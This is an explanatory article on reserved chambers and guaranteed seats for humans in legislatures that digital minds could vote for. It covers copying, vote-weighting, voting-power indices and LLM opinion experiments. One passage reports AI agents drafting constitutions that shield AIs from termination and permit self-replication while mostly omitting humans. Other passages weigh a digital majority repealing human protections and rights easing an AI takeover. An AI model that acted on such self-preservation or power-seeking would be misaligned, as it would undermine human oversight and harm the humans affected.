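# Reserved chambers and guaranteed seats for humans in legislatures shared with digital minds

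## What problem would guaranteed seats for humans solve?

A constitutional guarantee of seats for humans would keep part of a legislature in human hands, however small a share of the voters humans became. It would solve a problem that no country has yet, but that could arise if a country gave the vote to digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. Some of these would be AI systems. Others would be uploads (also called brain emulations, or "ems"), which engineers would make by copying the structure of a particular human brain. Because software is easy to copy, digital minds could outnumber humans within a few years, and under ordinary democratic rules they would then govern.

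No AI system votes in any public election today, so the question arises only if AI systems are given the vote in the future. Even the systems closest to holding office are far from having a vote. The United Arab Emirates' National Artificial Intelligence System was to join the cabinet in January 2026 as an advisory member, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). Albania's government calls its AI system Diella a minister. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the country's Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind the appointment, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). In October 2026 the court left the decrees in force but stressed that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers.

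### The copying problem

One person, one vote rests on the unstated assumption that nobody can manufacture voters. This assumption is safe among humans, because a child takes about eighteen years to reach voting age and often doesn't support the party their parents hoped for. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that anyone with the hardware can copy a digital mind exactly and quickly, and that builders can keep adding hardware for as long as its output pays for it. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Each copy also starts out as an adult with the original's opinions.

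Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary democratic principles would entitle an enormous digital supermajority to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. They also think that competition from cheap digital labour could push wages below what a human needs to live on. Many humans would then depend on benefits or property, and the digital majority would set the rules for both.

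In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the legal scholar Calo (2015) posed the problem as a puzzle, the "Copy or Vote Paradox". An AI announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can refute it. It cites *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right, and claims a right to copy itself because it can reproduce in no other way. The copies then ask to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually they ask for the vote. Humans can hold both rights because they reproduce slowly, but Calo thought a being that can copy itself without limit would overwhelm the system of government if it held both. He did not say which right the law should withhold. He raised the puzzle to explain why his article left out conscious machines, at a time when he saw little sign of human-level AI.

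Copying also makes it unclear what counts as one voter. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, observe that "one person, one vote" assumes that persons are separate and easy to count, but an artificial person could split into identical duplicates, merge them again, or restore itself from a saved copy. If a system runs as a thousand copies on polling day and as one the day after, it might deserve one vote or a thousand, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is a clear answer.

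In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds. Otherwise, an election goes to whoever can pay for the most copies. This argument depends on the minds' reliable support, because a digital population with opinions as varied as those of humans could outnumber humans without anyone having bought the result. Some democrats might accept that, and *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of the earlier paper, lists humans becoming a tiny electoral minority as a possible outcome.

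Shulman and Bostrom concede that limits on creating digital minds would infringe reproductive liberty if a state applied them to humans. And because a limit on copying is only a law, digital minds who already hold a majority could vote to relax it. Guaranteed seats are an alternative to regulating creation. Everyone keeps a vote, but the constitution changes how votes turn into seats or laws.

### A hundred seats

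In a hypothetical country, 100 million human voters elect a 100-seat assembly by proportional representation, so a group's seats match its share of the vote. For simplicity, this example assumes that humans vote for human candidates and digital minds for digital ones. At first, humans hold all 100 seats. The country then gives the vote to 900 million digital minds. Humans are now a tenth of the one billion voters, so they win ten seats.

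In general, with H human voters and D digital voters, humans win 100 × H / (H + D) seats, and the voting system doesn't limit D to 900 million. If D doubles to 1.8 billion, humans win about five seats. After four doublings, at 14.4 billion, they are entitled to less than one. If hardware allowed, a single mind whose numbers doubled every month would pass 900 million in thirty months. Each human would still have one vote, equal to everyone else's, but humans as a group would lose seats.

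One way to prevent it is a human-only chamber. Many legislatures have two chambers, or houses, and a bill normally has to pass both to become law. Under this design, one house is open to all citizens, and only humans may sit in the other. Suppose the open house votes 90–10 to cut payments to humans, and the human chamber rejects the bill. If the chamber has an absolute veto, the bill dies. If it has a suspensive veto, the bill is only delayed and takes effect after, say, a year. The human chamber is better at blocking or delaying bills than at passing them, because a bill it wants must still get through the open house, where humans have ten votes.

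The alternative is reserved seats, a fixed share of a single assembly that only members of a stated group may hold. If the constitution reserves 30 of the 100 seats for humans, they hold 30 after the enfranchisement instead of 10, and they still hold 30 after the digital population doubles again. Thirty members can speak, sit on committees and bargain. They may decide the outcome when the other seventy are divided, but they lose when the seventy vote together.

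A fixed share also makes votes unequal, and the inequality grows with the digital population. With 900 million digital voters, each human seat represents 3.3 million humans and each digital seat represents 12.9 million digital minds, so a human vote carries almost four times the weight of a digital vote.

| Digital voters | Human share of the electorate | Human seats under proportionality | Human seats with 30 reserved | Weight of a human vote, with 30 reserved (digital vote = 1) |
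|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million | 10% | 10 | 30 | 3.9 |
| 1.8 billion | 5.3% | 5 | 30 | 7.7 |
| 14.4 billion | 0.7% | 1 at most | 30 | 62 |

If the thirty seats are a minimum that humans may exceed, the guarantee has no effect at first, because humans would win at least thirty seats on numbers alone until digital voters passed about 233 million. After that, the guarantee would matter more each time the number of digital voters doubled.

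Both designs avoid part of the problem of how to count digital minds. The number of seats reserved for humans, whether in a shared chamber or their own, doesn't depend on whether a system with a thousand copies counts as one person or a thousand. Digital voters would still have to settle that question among themselves to divide the other seats. The constitution would also have to define "human", and uploads of human minds make that harder.

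### Would digital minds ever get the vote?

If digital minds never gain political rights, guaranteed seats for humans would have no problem to solve, and current law points that way. AI systems are not legal persons in the United States, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep it that way. The commentary calls those laws premature, but warns that if AI systems could vote, one firm might make enough copies to concentrate political power in its own hands. It suggests that a narrow ban on AI voting would address this risk better than a ban on every kind of legal status. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a case for giving digital people rights such as property and contract, but cautions that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate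 power.

The argument for the vote starts from how closely such a mind might resemble a citizen. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an AI with the cognitive makeup of an ordinary human adult. She has much the same interest as anyone else in shaping the laws and economic rules that govern her circumstances, but she has no say in them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar conclusion from John Rawls's view that the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good make a person a full and equal member of society. They argue that an AI could have both capacities without being able to feel anything, and that it would then have a claim to full political enfranchisement, though they think no current system qualifies. They expect that the terms of shared citizenship will need rethinking, since principles written for humans may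 not fit beings that can split into multiple copies.

Human citizens may be slow to agree. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, most of them researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers, other academics or professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as one capable of subjective experience, which is narrower than "a mind that runs on computers", and asked respondents to consider only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's. The median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that such minds would exist by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050.

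Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. Respondents estimated what proportion of human adults in countries with digital minds would, ten years after its creation, favour granting digital minds civil rights beyond basic protection from harm. The median of the fifty answers was 30 per cent and the mean was 32.3 per cent. Only a tenth of the respondents expected a majority to be in favour. For basic protection from harm, the median, also from fifty answers, was 50 per cent.

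These are guesses about future public opinion, and individual answers varied widely. The sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. The question used self-ownership as its example of a civil right, so support for giving digital minds the vote could be lower still. Caviola and Saad also struggled to find a suitable rule for telling one digital mind from another, so they gave respondents none. The survey still gives some sense of scale for the 900 million in the example. The median forecast was that the combined welfare capacity of digital minds would match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one, although welfare capacity doesn't measure the number of minds.

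If the forecast of public opinion is roughly right, human voters will decide whether digital minds get the vote, and most will oppose it. Guaranteed seats would then have a second use, because reluctant voters could make them a condition of their consent. Humans would also write the guarantee while they were still the only voters, so the digital minds bound by it would have had no vote on it.

### A majority that wants the guarantee gone

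A digital majority might come to resent those terms. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether discrimination between humans and digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy, and digital citizens whose votes counted for a quarter as much as a human's, or a sixtieth, could ask the same question more angrily. Shulman and Bostrom hope that designers could create digital minds that support the arrangement. If that works, humans are fairly safe even without reserved seats, because a contented majority wouldn't want to take anything from them. The guarantee matters only if that fails, so any design should be judged by whether the guarantee would still protect humans once a majority wanted to abolish it.

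The usual defence is entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Constitutions commonly require a larger majority in the legislature, or a referendum. Neither helps much in the example, because the digital members have 70 votes, more than the 67 needed for a two-thirds majority, and 900 million digital voters would outnumber 100 million human voters in a referendum. Requiring the consent of the human chamber, or of most of the human members voting separately, would work better, because the majority could not lawfully end the guarantee without human agreement. The majority could still try to end it unlawfully, or keep the seats and move the real decisions elsewhere.

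## What has been proposed for legislatures shared by humans and digital minds?

Most proposals for sharing a state with digital minds would change who votes or how much each vote counts, not the legislature. None of the proposals below reserves a chamber, a veto or a fixed share of seats for humans. Many are only a sentence or a paragraph in works about something else. The only rule specific enough to test on an example makes all copies of a person share that person's single vote.

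### Weaker political rights for some digital minds

Bostrom and Shulman come close to proposing a voting rule. They hold that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence, but that a state might still have practical reasons to treat them differently in law. For example, it might give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds of a different origin, so that people have less to gain from making such copies.

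Bostrom and Shulman don't say whether the copies would lose the vote, wait for it or cast a weaker one. Whatever the penalty, the copies would be punished for somebody else's offence. The rule also has no effect on lawful copies. If the law allows 900 million digital minds, as in the hundred-seat example, humans still get ten seats.

They suggest that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible natural resources and wealth, for example 10 per cent, rather than a fixed share of legislative seats. They present this as the least strongly supported of three minimum claims. In a separate comparison, humans get 0.01 per cent of resources, and the rest goes to digital minds that benefit far more from them. An ordinary human might find this at least 90 per cent as good as humans getting everything, because a society with digital minds would be so rich.

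A tiny share of a legislature's seats is less useful to humans than a tiny share of vast wealth. One ten-thousandth of an astronomical fortune is still a fortune, but one ten-thousandth of a hundred seats is less than one seat, and ninety members can outvote even ten.

Another approach would give different minds different political roles. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo, who directs New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a government must consider, from participants, who also take part in its decisions. Ordinary adult humans are both. Digital minds could be stakeholders only, as many people think animals should be, but AIs may have the language and agency that animals lack.

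Sebo also asks whether votes should have unequal weights, since some minds are more likely than others to matter morally. Humans would probably rank humans above AIs, and AIs would rank AIs above humans. Equal weights would avoid that dispute but would give a full vote to beings that may not matter morally at all. He leaves the choice open, and says that if democracy survives in such a population, it will have to take a very different form.

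Sebo's remarks on copies bear more directly on guaranteed seats. If the purpose of voting is to pool different perspectives and find the truth, a million minds that reason identically add little to what one of them would contribute. If the purpose is to add up preferences, each of the million counts, and Sebo thinks that on the current understanding of democracy they might be entitled to win. On the first view, humans could argue for reserved seats because they would bring a perspective that copying can't supply. On the second, they would need the usual argument for minority protection, that some matters shouldn't be decided by majority vote.

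The right to vote could also depend on power. Two AIs might have equally rich inner lives, but one sits at the centre of government and shapes its decisions more than any voter could, while the other is less capable than a human and can contest decisions that ignore its interests only by voting. There is a case for giving only the weaker AI the vote, because the stronger one already has too much influence. But this would not limit the number of AI voters, since a firm could run a hundred million copies of the weaker one. An upgrade could also make a weak AI powerful between elections, and somebody would have to decide when it no longer qualified to vote.

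### One vote shared among a person's copies

*3. Uploading*, an essay in an online series on AI and ethics, proposes the main alternative to guaranteed seats: one vote for each original biological person. If scanning destroys the brain, the upload inherits the person's vote. If the person survives, they share the vote with the upload and any further copies.

Suppose a woman called Ana survives being uploaded, and the upload copies itself until there are nine uploads. If every mind had a vote, Ana and her uploads would cast ten votes. Under the sharing rule they would cast one between them, or a tenth each if they split it equally. Another 990 uploads would cut each share to a thousandth, but the group would still have one vote, so nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

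The rule is less helpful to humans who remain biological. Suppose the 900 million digital minds in the earlier example, a country with 100 million humans, are all uploads of living citizens. If each citizen splits one vote equally with their uploads, the biological humans' share of the vote depends on how many copies each citizen made.

| Who made the 900 million uploads | Biological share if every mind has a vote | Biological share if copies split one vote |
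|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 10 million people, 90 uploads each | 10% | 90.1% |
| All 100 million people, 9 uploads each | 10% | 10% |

In the last case, the rule makes no difference to biological humans. It stops one person's copies from outvoting everyone else, but it can't stop uploads as a group from outvoting the people they came from.

*3. Uploading* leaves open how copies should divide the vote, and another division would better protect biological humans' share. If each act of copying halved the copier's vote, Ana and her first upload would have half a vote each, and the other eight uploads would get their shares from the first upload's half. Biological humans would then keep at least half of all votes, provided nobody made more than one upload directly or gave up their body when uploading.

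The essay also gives a practical reason for letting uploads vote. People who expected uploading to make them second-class citizens would refuse to upload, or would campaign for uploads' rights while still alive. Future uploads, unlike AIs without human originals, therefore have a constituency among today's voters.

Uploads might still object to a tenth of a vote. *3. Uploading* treats a person and all their copies as one unit of moral worth, with one set of human rights shared among them. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If they are right, each of Ana's uploads has as much at stake in an election as she does. Some rights are also hard to divide. A hundredth of a minimum income, for example, might not be enough to keep a mind running.

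Copies also become less alike over time. An upload that has lived separately from Ana for thirty years may agree with her about very little, yet the two would still share a vote. The state could give each copy a full vote after a waiting period, as it does with children, but people could then gain extra votes by copying themselves far enough in advance.

Enforcing the rule would be intrusive because officials would have to trace every upload to its original. Bostrom and Shulman already think society would need to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running a digital mind, and to monitor privately owned computers.

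Vote-sharing is even harder to apply to AIs that weren't copied from a person. An AI that learned from the writing of millions of people has no single person's vote to inherit. The state could treat each AI model as an original and make its running copies share one vote, but a developer who wanted a thousand votes could then train a thousand slightly different models. Alternatively, an AI could share its maker's vote, but most AIs are made by companies, which have no vote to share, so this rule would in effect bar most AIs from voting.

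Some minds would fall between the two groups. Emma, the imaginary digital mind in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, starts out as a composite of brain scans from thousands of volunteers. She might claim a fraction of each volunteer's vote or a whole vote of her own, and a rule that allots votes by counting originals doesn't determine which she should get.

Even for uploads, voting is only part of the problem. Uploads may think faster than biological humans, keep backups and merge with similar copies. *3. Uploading* predicts that they would outcompete biological humans unless the law forbade or offset these advantages. The essay proposes a legal system run by a superintelligent AI that reliably serves human interests, but nobody yet knows how to build such an AI.

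### Separate institutions for humans and AIs

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitutional order. They mention an alternative in which the two groups live under something like Rawls's "law of peoples", the principles he thought decent peoples would accept for dealing with one another. Each group might have its own principles of justice, with mutual recognition and some points of contact between their constitutions. Perhaps a human could opt in to the artificial persons' constitution, or the other way round. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say they cannot begin to answer these questions.

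If humans and digital minds had separate constitutional orders, humans would have a legislature to themselves. But the two groups would still draw on the same energy and materials, and some joint body would probably have to settle disputes over these resources. Its founders would still have to decide how many seats humans get.

Either arrangement might also fail to last. Rawls thought people have reason to accept fair terms because they are roughly equal in power, vulnerable to one another and need to cooperate because resources are limited. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that these conditions may not hold for beings that can copy themselves and exist indefinitely. A digital majority that didn't need human cooperation would have less reason to honour a treaty with humans or a guarantee of human seats.

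*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a looser separation. It describes certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and borrows from federalism and the separation of powers to make the four check one another. The argument depends on the influence AI systems already have, for example in screening job applicants and deciding on loans, so it doesn't require treating AIs as persons or settling whether they are conscious. That influence doesn't come from voting, so a human chamber could pass or block laws about it but could not control it directly.

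In *Synthetic Chamber*, Staunæs and Malý propose roughly the reverse of a human-only house. Their chamber would use AI to bring long-term and non-human interests, which current politics excludes, into a human political system. Groups of AI agents would argue and produce a range of opinions that the public could audit and legislatures could answer openly. The agents would keep disagreements visible instead of working towards a consensus. The design builds on Christopher Stone's idea of legal guardians for nature and Bruno Latour's "Parliament of Things". In a state with a digital majority, humans could also need such a chamber, but they would want the power to block laws as well as to be heard.

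### Constitutions drafted by AI agents

A digital majority might write protections for humans without being asked. In the closest thing to a test of this, Ricaud and Galushko (2026, *Can AI agents make law?*) had AI agents draft constitutions for an imaginary AI nation in a virtual world. They ran forty sessions in April 2026 with models from six families, including Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek. In each session, a single model played every part: a neutral secretary and five debaters, among them a libertarian, a communitarian and an expert on digital rights. Half the sessions added an authoritarian character, the "Hegemon". The virtual world was described as open to humans in half the sessions and closed to them in the rest.

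The debaters first wrote proposals separately, then commented on one another's anonymised proposals and made final arguments. The secretary turned the results into a constitution, and the debaters voted on it line by line. The forty drafts contained 627 clauses. Many protected AIs, for example from arbitrary termination or from losing the computing resources they need to run. One clause let an agent use at most 2 per cent of its computing allocation each day to replicate itself, and required the approval of 70 per cent of designated "resource-stewards" for anything beyond routine maintenance.

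Only 13 of the 40 drafts mentioned humans, in 33 of the 627 clauses. Opening the virtual world to humans raised the number of drafts that mentioned them from 4 out of 20 to 9 out of 20. Gemini wrote 18 of the 33 clauses and Mistral wrote 9.

Ricaud and Galushko attribute the result to their instructions, which cast humans as visitors to a world that AIs owned and left them out of the list of rights and obligations to draft. They conclude that anyone who wants a constitution to make AIs accountable to humans has to ask for it. The result is weak evidence of what a real digital electorate would do, since one model talking to itself in several roles has no interests at stake, and newer models might behave differently. Still, it gives humans a reason to write any guarantee themselves.

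The Hegemon's record is also relevant to a permanent minority, because its one vote in six could not defeat a provision. Ricaud and Galushko found no difference in themes between the drafts written with the Hegemon and the others. The character agreed to everything in two model families, but the themes were no different even in another family where it voted against 94 per cent of the provisions.

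### Refusing AI personhood altogether

Some American legislators would rather keep digital minds out of politics entirely. Alexander and Caviola (2026), who call such laws premature in their AI Frontiers commentary, trace these "exclusion bills" to Idaho. In 2022 Tammy Nichols, then a state representative, introduced a bill to deny legal personhood to environmental entities, inanimate objects, animals and AI systems. Public debate at the time was mainly about animal rights and environmentalism. Idaho enacted the bill that year, North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee now has a similar law. By September 2026, legislators in twelve states had introduced such bills.

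Recent bills concentrate on AI. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from activities such as marrying, owning property or holding corporate office. Many sponsors give religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, appealed to the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God.

The four laws in force change little for now, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. According to Alexander and Caviola, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in their rulings. The laws may also leave a gap, because they don't address whether AI agents may run a corporation, which is already a legal person.

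One argument for excluding digital minds is that a badly designed form of personhood could let companies shift blame for harm onto their AI systems. Another is that an AI with rights to own property and make contracts might accumulate great wealth or political power, although Alexander and Caviola note that a sufficiently powerful AI might do so without legal status. A third is that digital voters would be easy to copy. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), endorsed by a wide range of political and civil organisations, goes further than the state laws. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that it opposes both legal personhood for AI and the design of AI systems that would deserve it.

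Alexander and Caviola argue against exclusion on the grounds that some legal status might make AI agents safer. A court could deter an agent with its own goals by threatening to take away the money or computing power it needs to pursue them. This could work even if the agent isn't conscious, just as a fine can deter a corporation. Voting might also teach AI agents human norms of civic duty. Nobody has shown that either effect would occur, and Alexander and Caviola call for small trials before any legislature decides. They also object to legislatures declaring AI non-conscious while scientists still disagree.

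Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the more basic objection that if an AI has the capacities that make someone a person, its claim to respect doesn't depend on whether a legislature grants it. In their view, the choice humans have is whether to create such beings.

Whether denying an AI personhood would also defeat its claim to vote depends on who belongs in a democratic electorate. The two leading answers in democratic theory are everyone whose interests a decision affects and everyone subject to the resulting law. Counting every interest would include far too much, since even a virus has goals of a sort, so defenders of the first answer usually mean beings with a mental life. By that standard, a conscious AI would qualify whatever its legal status.

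The second answer depends on what it means to be subject to the law. If only legal persons are subject to it, a state can remove AIs' claim to vote by denying them personhood, which makes exclusion very easy to justify. If being subject to the law means being able to follow rules, or to judge whether an authority is legitimate, the claim depends on what the AI can do, so no statute can remove it.

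Humans can also keep AIs out while they are the only voters, but if an exclusion law is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could repeal it by a simple majority. The ban Alexander and Caviola suggest, which covers only voting, would have the same weakness unless it were written into a constitution. If a later generation repealed it, digital minds would gain the vote for a legislature with no seats reserved for humans, unless the repeal also reserved some.

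## How much power does a fixed share of seats give?

Thirty seats out of a hundred can give humans more than 30 per cent of the power in an assembly, or none at all. The result depends mainly on how the other seventy members divide, which a constitution can't fix in advance.

### Two ways to measure power

A member is pivotal on a bill if it passes when they vote yes and fails when they vote no. A party whose members always vote together counts as one voter with many votes. Felsenthal and Machover, in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers*, trace the study of voting power to Lionel Penrose. In 1946 he proposed measuring it as the probability that a voter is pivotal when everyone else votes at random. With n voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and the measure is the fraction of those in which the voter is pivotal. It runs from 0, for a voter who never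 affects the result, to 1, for a dictator.

The American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented the idea in 1965, but he cared only about voters' relative power. The Penrose-Banzhaf index therefore divides each voter's score by the sum of all scores, so the shares add up to 1.

The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, is based on a model in which voters come out in favour of a bill one at a time, in random order. The pivotal voter is the one who brings the total up to the number required. With n voters there are n! possible orders, and a voter's index is the fraction in which that voter is pivotal.

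### Thirty human seats

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes, the thirty human members vote together, and the digital members form parties of 40 and 30. Any two of the three groups can pass a bill. The human members decide the outcome only when the digital parties disagree, which happens in two of the four ways those parties can vote, so humans score a half on Penrose's measure. Each digital party also scores a half, which gives all three groups a Penrose-Banzhaf index of one third. The Shapley-Shubik index, which considers every order in which the groups could join a coalition, is also one third for each, because the second group to join always completes the majority and each group is second in two of the six possible orders. Both indices therefore give the 40-seat party no more power than either 30-seat group.

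If twelve seats then move from the smaller digital party to the larger, leaving them with 18 and 52, the larger party can pass or defeat any bill alone. Humans therefore have no power, just as they would have none against a single bloc of 70.

| Digital parties | Chance that humans are pivotal | Humans' Penrose-Banzhaf index | Humans' Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 52 and 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
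| 40 and 30 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 45, 15 and 10 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Suppose 30 human members vote as a bloc in a 100-seat legislature, and the digital members are split into parties of 45, 15 and 10. The largest party can form a majority with any one of the other three groups, while those three can form a majority without it only if they all agree. The 30 human members therefore have exactly as much voting power as the digital party of ten.

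Guaranteeing humans more seats wouldn't necessarily give them more power. If all the digital members of a 100-seat chamber vote together, humans are as powerless with 49 seats as with one. With 50 they can block a bill, and with 51 they can pass one.

### A vote that could never matter

The founders of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, gave Luxembourg a vote with no power, apparently by accident. Under the weighted voting rule used in the Council of Ministers from 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg could change the outcome only if the other countries' yes votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because they all had two or four votes and their total was always even. Belgium, with one more vote than Luxembourg, could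 change the outcome in 6 of the 32 ways the others could vote.

In practice this did little harm. Many Council decisions required unanimity until the end of 1965, according to the European history archive CVCE (2006), and Felsenthal and Machover add that the Council seldom used weighted voting between 1966 and 1972. Luxembourg's vote could also matter in one situation, which *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) criticizes textbooks for omitting. The 12-vote rule applied alone only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. On other matters decided by weighted voting, at least four of the six countries also had to agree. If only Germany, France and Italy were in favour, they had 12 votes but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. This was the only one of the 32 ways the other five countries could vote in which Luxembourg's vote decided the result.

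Luxembourg's power also changed as other countries joined. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that it rose in 1973, 1981 and 1995, and they attribute the increases mostly to blunders in allocating votes. Under the 1981 rule Luxembourg had two votes and Denmark three, but swapping their vote counts would never have changed a result. Thirty human seats could likewise gain or lose power after every election, even if the guarantee stayed the same.

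### How many seats does it take to block a law?

Humans can make their power less dependent on digital parties if laws need more than a bare majority. Suppose a law needs a share q of all the seats and a united group holds a share s. If the group votes no, the most the law can get is 1 − s. The group can therefore stop the law without help only if 1 − s is less than q, or in other words if

s > 1 − q.

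In a 100-seat legislature, humans need 34 seats to block a law that requires 67 votes, and 26 to block one that requires 75. Thirty seats are enough only when a law requires at least 71 votes, so they are four too few to block an amendment under the two-thirds majority that many constitutions require.

The Council of Ministers' rule happened to be close to that line. Felsenthal and Machover report that its quota stayed at about 71 per cent of the votes through four enlargements, so countries with about 29 per cent could block a decision.

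With 34 seats against a digital bloc of 66 and a 67-vote rule, however, humans can block every law but cannot pass any without the bloc's help. The Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices both give each side half the power, but neither accounts for the possibility that one side is content with existing law. If the digital members split into two parties of 33, humans can pass a law with either party, and the digital parties still cannot pass anything without them. The human share of power then rises to 60 per cent on the Penrose-Banzhaf index and 67 per cent on the Shapley-Shubik index.

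A high threshold also makes it harder to pass anything. Felsenthal and Machover illustrate this with voters who toss coins under a 75 per cent rule. A bill passes with probability 5/16 if there are four voters, less than 1/25 if there are sixteen, and practically never if there are a hundred. Real legislators bargain, so the effect on them would be smaller, but even the European Union's present rule is demanding. According to *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026), only 13.2 per cent of possible combinations of countries can pass a decision. Humans who held 26 seats under a 75-vote rule could block harmful changes to a pension law, but they would struggle to pass improvements to it.

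The human members' power to block a law also depends on how the threshold is worded. If a law needs 67 of the hundred seats, a human member's absence has the same effect as a no vote. If it needs two thirds of the votes cast, a single human absence can let the law pass, because 66 out of 99 is exactly two thirds.

### Would humans vote as a bloc?

The example so far assumes that the thirty human members all vote the same way, which human politicians seldom do for long. Humans with jobs and humans living on benefits might want different things from a digital majority, and some human members might agree with that majority.

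Disagreement among humans weakens their blocking power most when they have only just enough seats to block a law. If humans hold 34 seats and a law needs 67 votes, the 66 digital members need only one human vote, and they could offer a great deal for it. Humans would need 39 seats to block a law even if five of their members voted for it.

Voting together is less clearly an advantage for humans when they aren't trying to block something. Under the Council's 1973 weights, the chances that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would each be pivotal summed to 0.2459, but Felsenthal and Machover calculate that a single bloc with all their votes would have had a 0.2031 chance of being pivotal. The individual chances don't add up to the bloc's chance because several countries may be pivotal in the same vote.

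### Would digital minds vote as a bloc?

How the seventy digital members divide matters far more to the humans than their own unity. The next table varies only that division, keeping the 51-vote rule and assuming the thirty humans vote together.

| How the digital members vote | Chance that humans are pivotal | Humans' Penrose-Banzhaf index | Humans' Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one bloc | 0% | 0% | 0% |
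| As two blocs of 35 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| As seven blocs of 10 | 71% | 38% | 38% |
| As 70 independent members | Over 99.9% | 99% | 42% |

In the last row, the thirty human votes almost always decide the outcome because seventy coin tosses almost always produce between 21 and 50 yes votes, and the human votes are decisive anywhere in that range. The Shapley-Shubik index is much lower because it treats every number of digital supporters from 0 to 70 as equally likely, and only 30 of those 71 numbers are in the range. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Shapley-Shubik index estimates a voter's share of a prize that the winners divide, such as jobs in a government. Penrose's measure concerns influence over whether a bill passes, which is closer to the purpose of guaranteeing seats for humans.

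If many digital minds are copied from each model or upload, the number of originals may matter more than the number of minds. Seventy members copied from seven originals might behave like those in the third row. Nobody can yet observe digital legislators with interests of their own, but experiments on language models give some idea of how alike copies and near-copies are.

Models from different companies can make very similar mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. With φ at about 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about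 2.6. Human panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. Models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different ones, so having several manufacturers might not produce much variety. But sharing errors about sentences is very different from sharing political interests.

Political answers can be uniform too. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), models answered survey questions as Americans from many demographic subgroups. In 80 per cent of the subgroups GPT-4 simulated, more than 95 per cent of respondents gave the same answer on abortion, compared with 40 per cent of subgroups in the real survey. Giving a model a persona may not fix this. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 AI personas values taken from a worldwide survey, and more than half failed to express those values from the start.

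Training can make copies of a model disagree more effectively than role-play can. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, took pairs of identical models and trained one on feedback that was 90 per cent Democratic and the other on feedback that was 90 per cent Republican. The feedback was synthetic, drawn from survey data. The copies then disagreed on 12 to 41 per cent of 160 new questions that divide the two parties, depending on the model. In a smaller experiment, giving both copies feedback from the whole population cut their disagreement from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent. If digital citizens worked like this, whoever controlled their training could influence whether they formed one party or several.

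Divisions do not always last. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) describes a population of Gemma agents that began evenly split between two extreme opinions and stayed split for a hundred rounds of interaction. In most of the same set-ups, Llama agents drifted towards the positive end of the scale. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), the share of Gemma communities with a right-leaning overall opinion rose from 75 to 96 per cent in eight rounds, while Llama communities barely changed.

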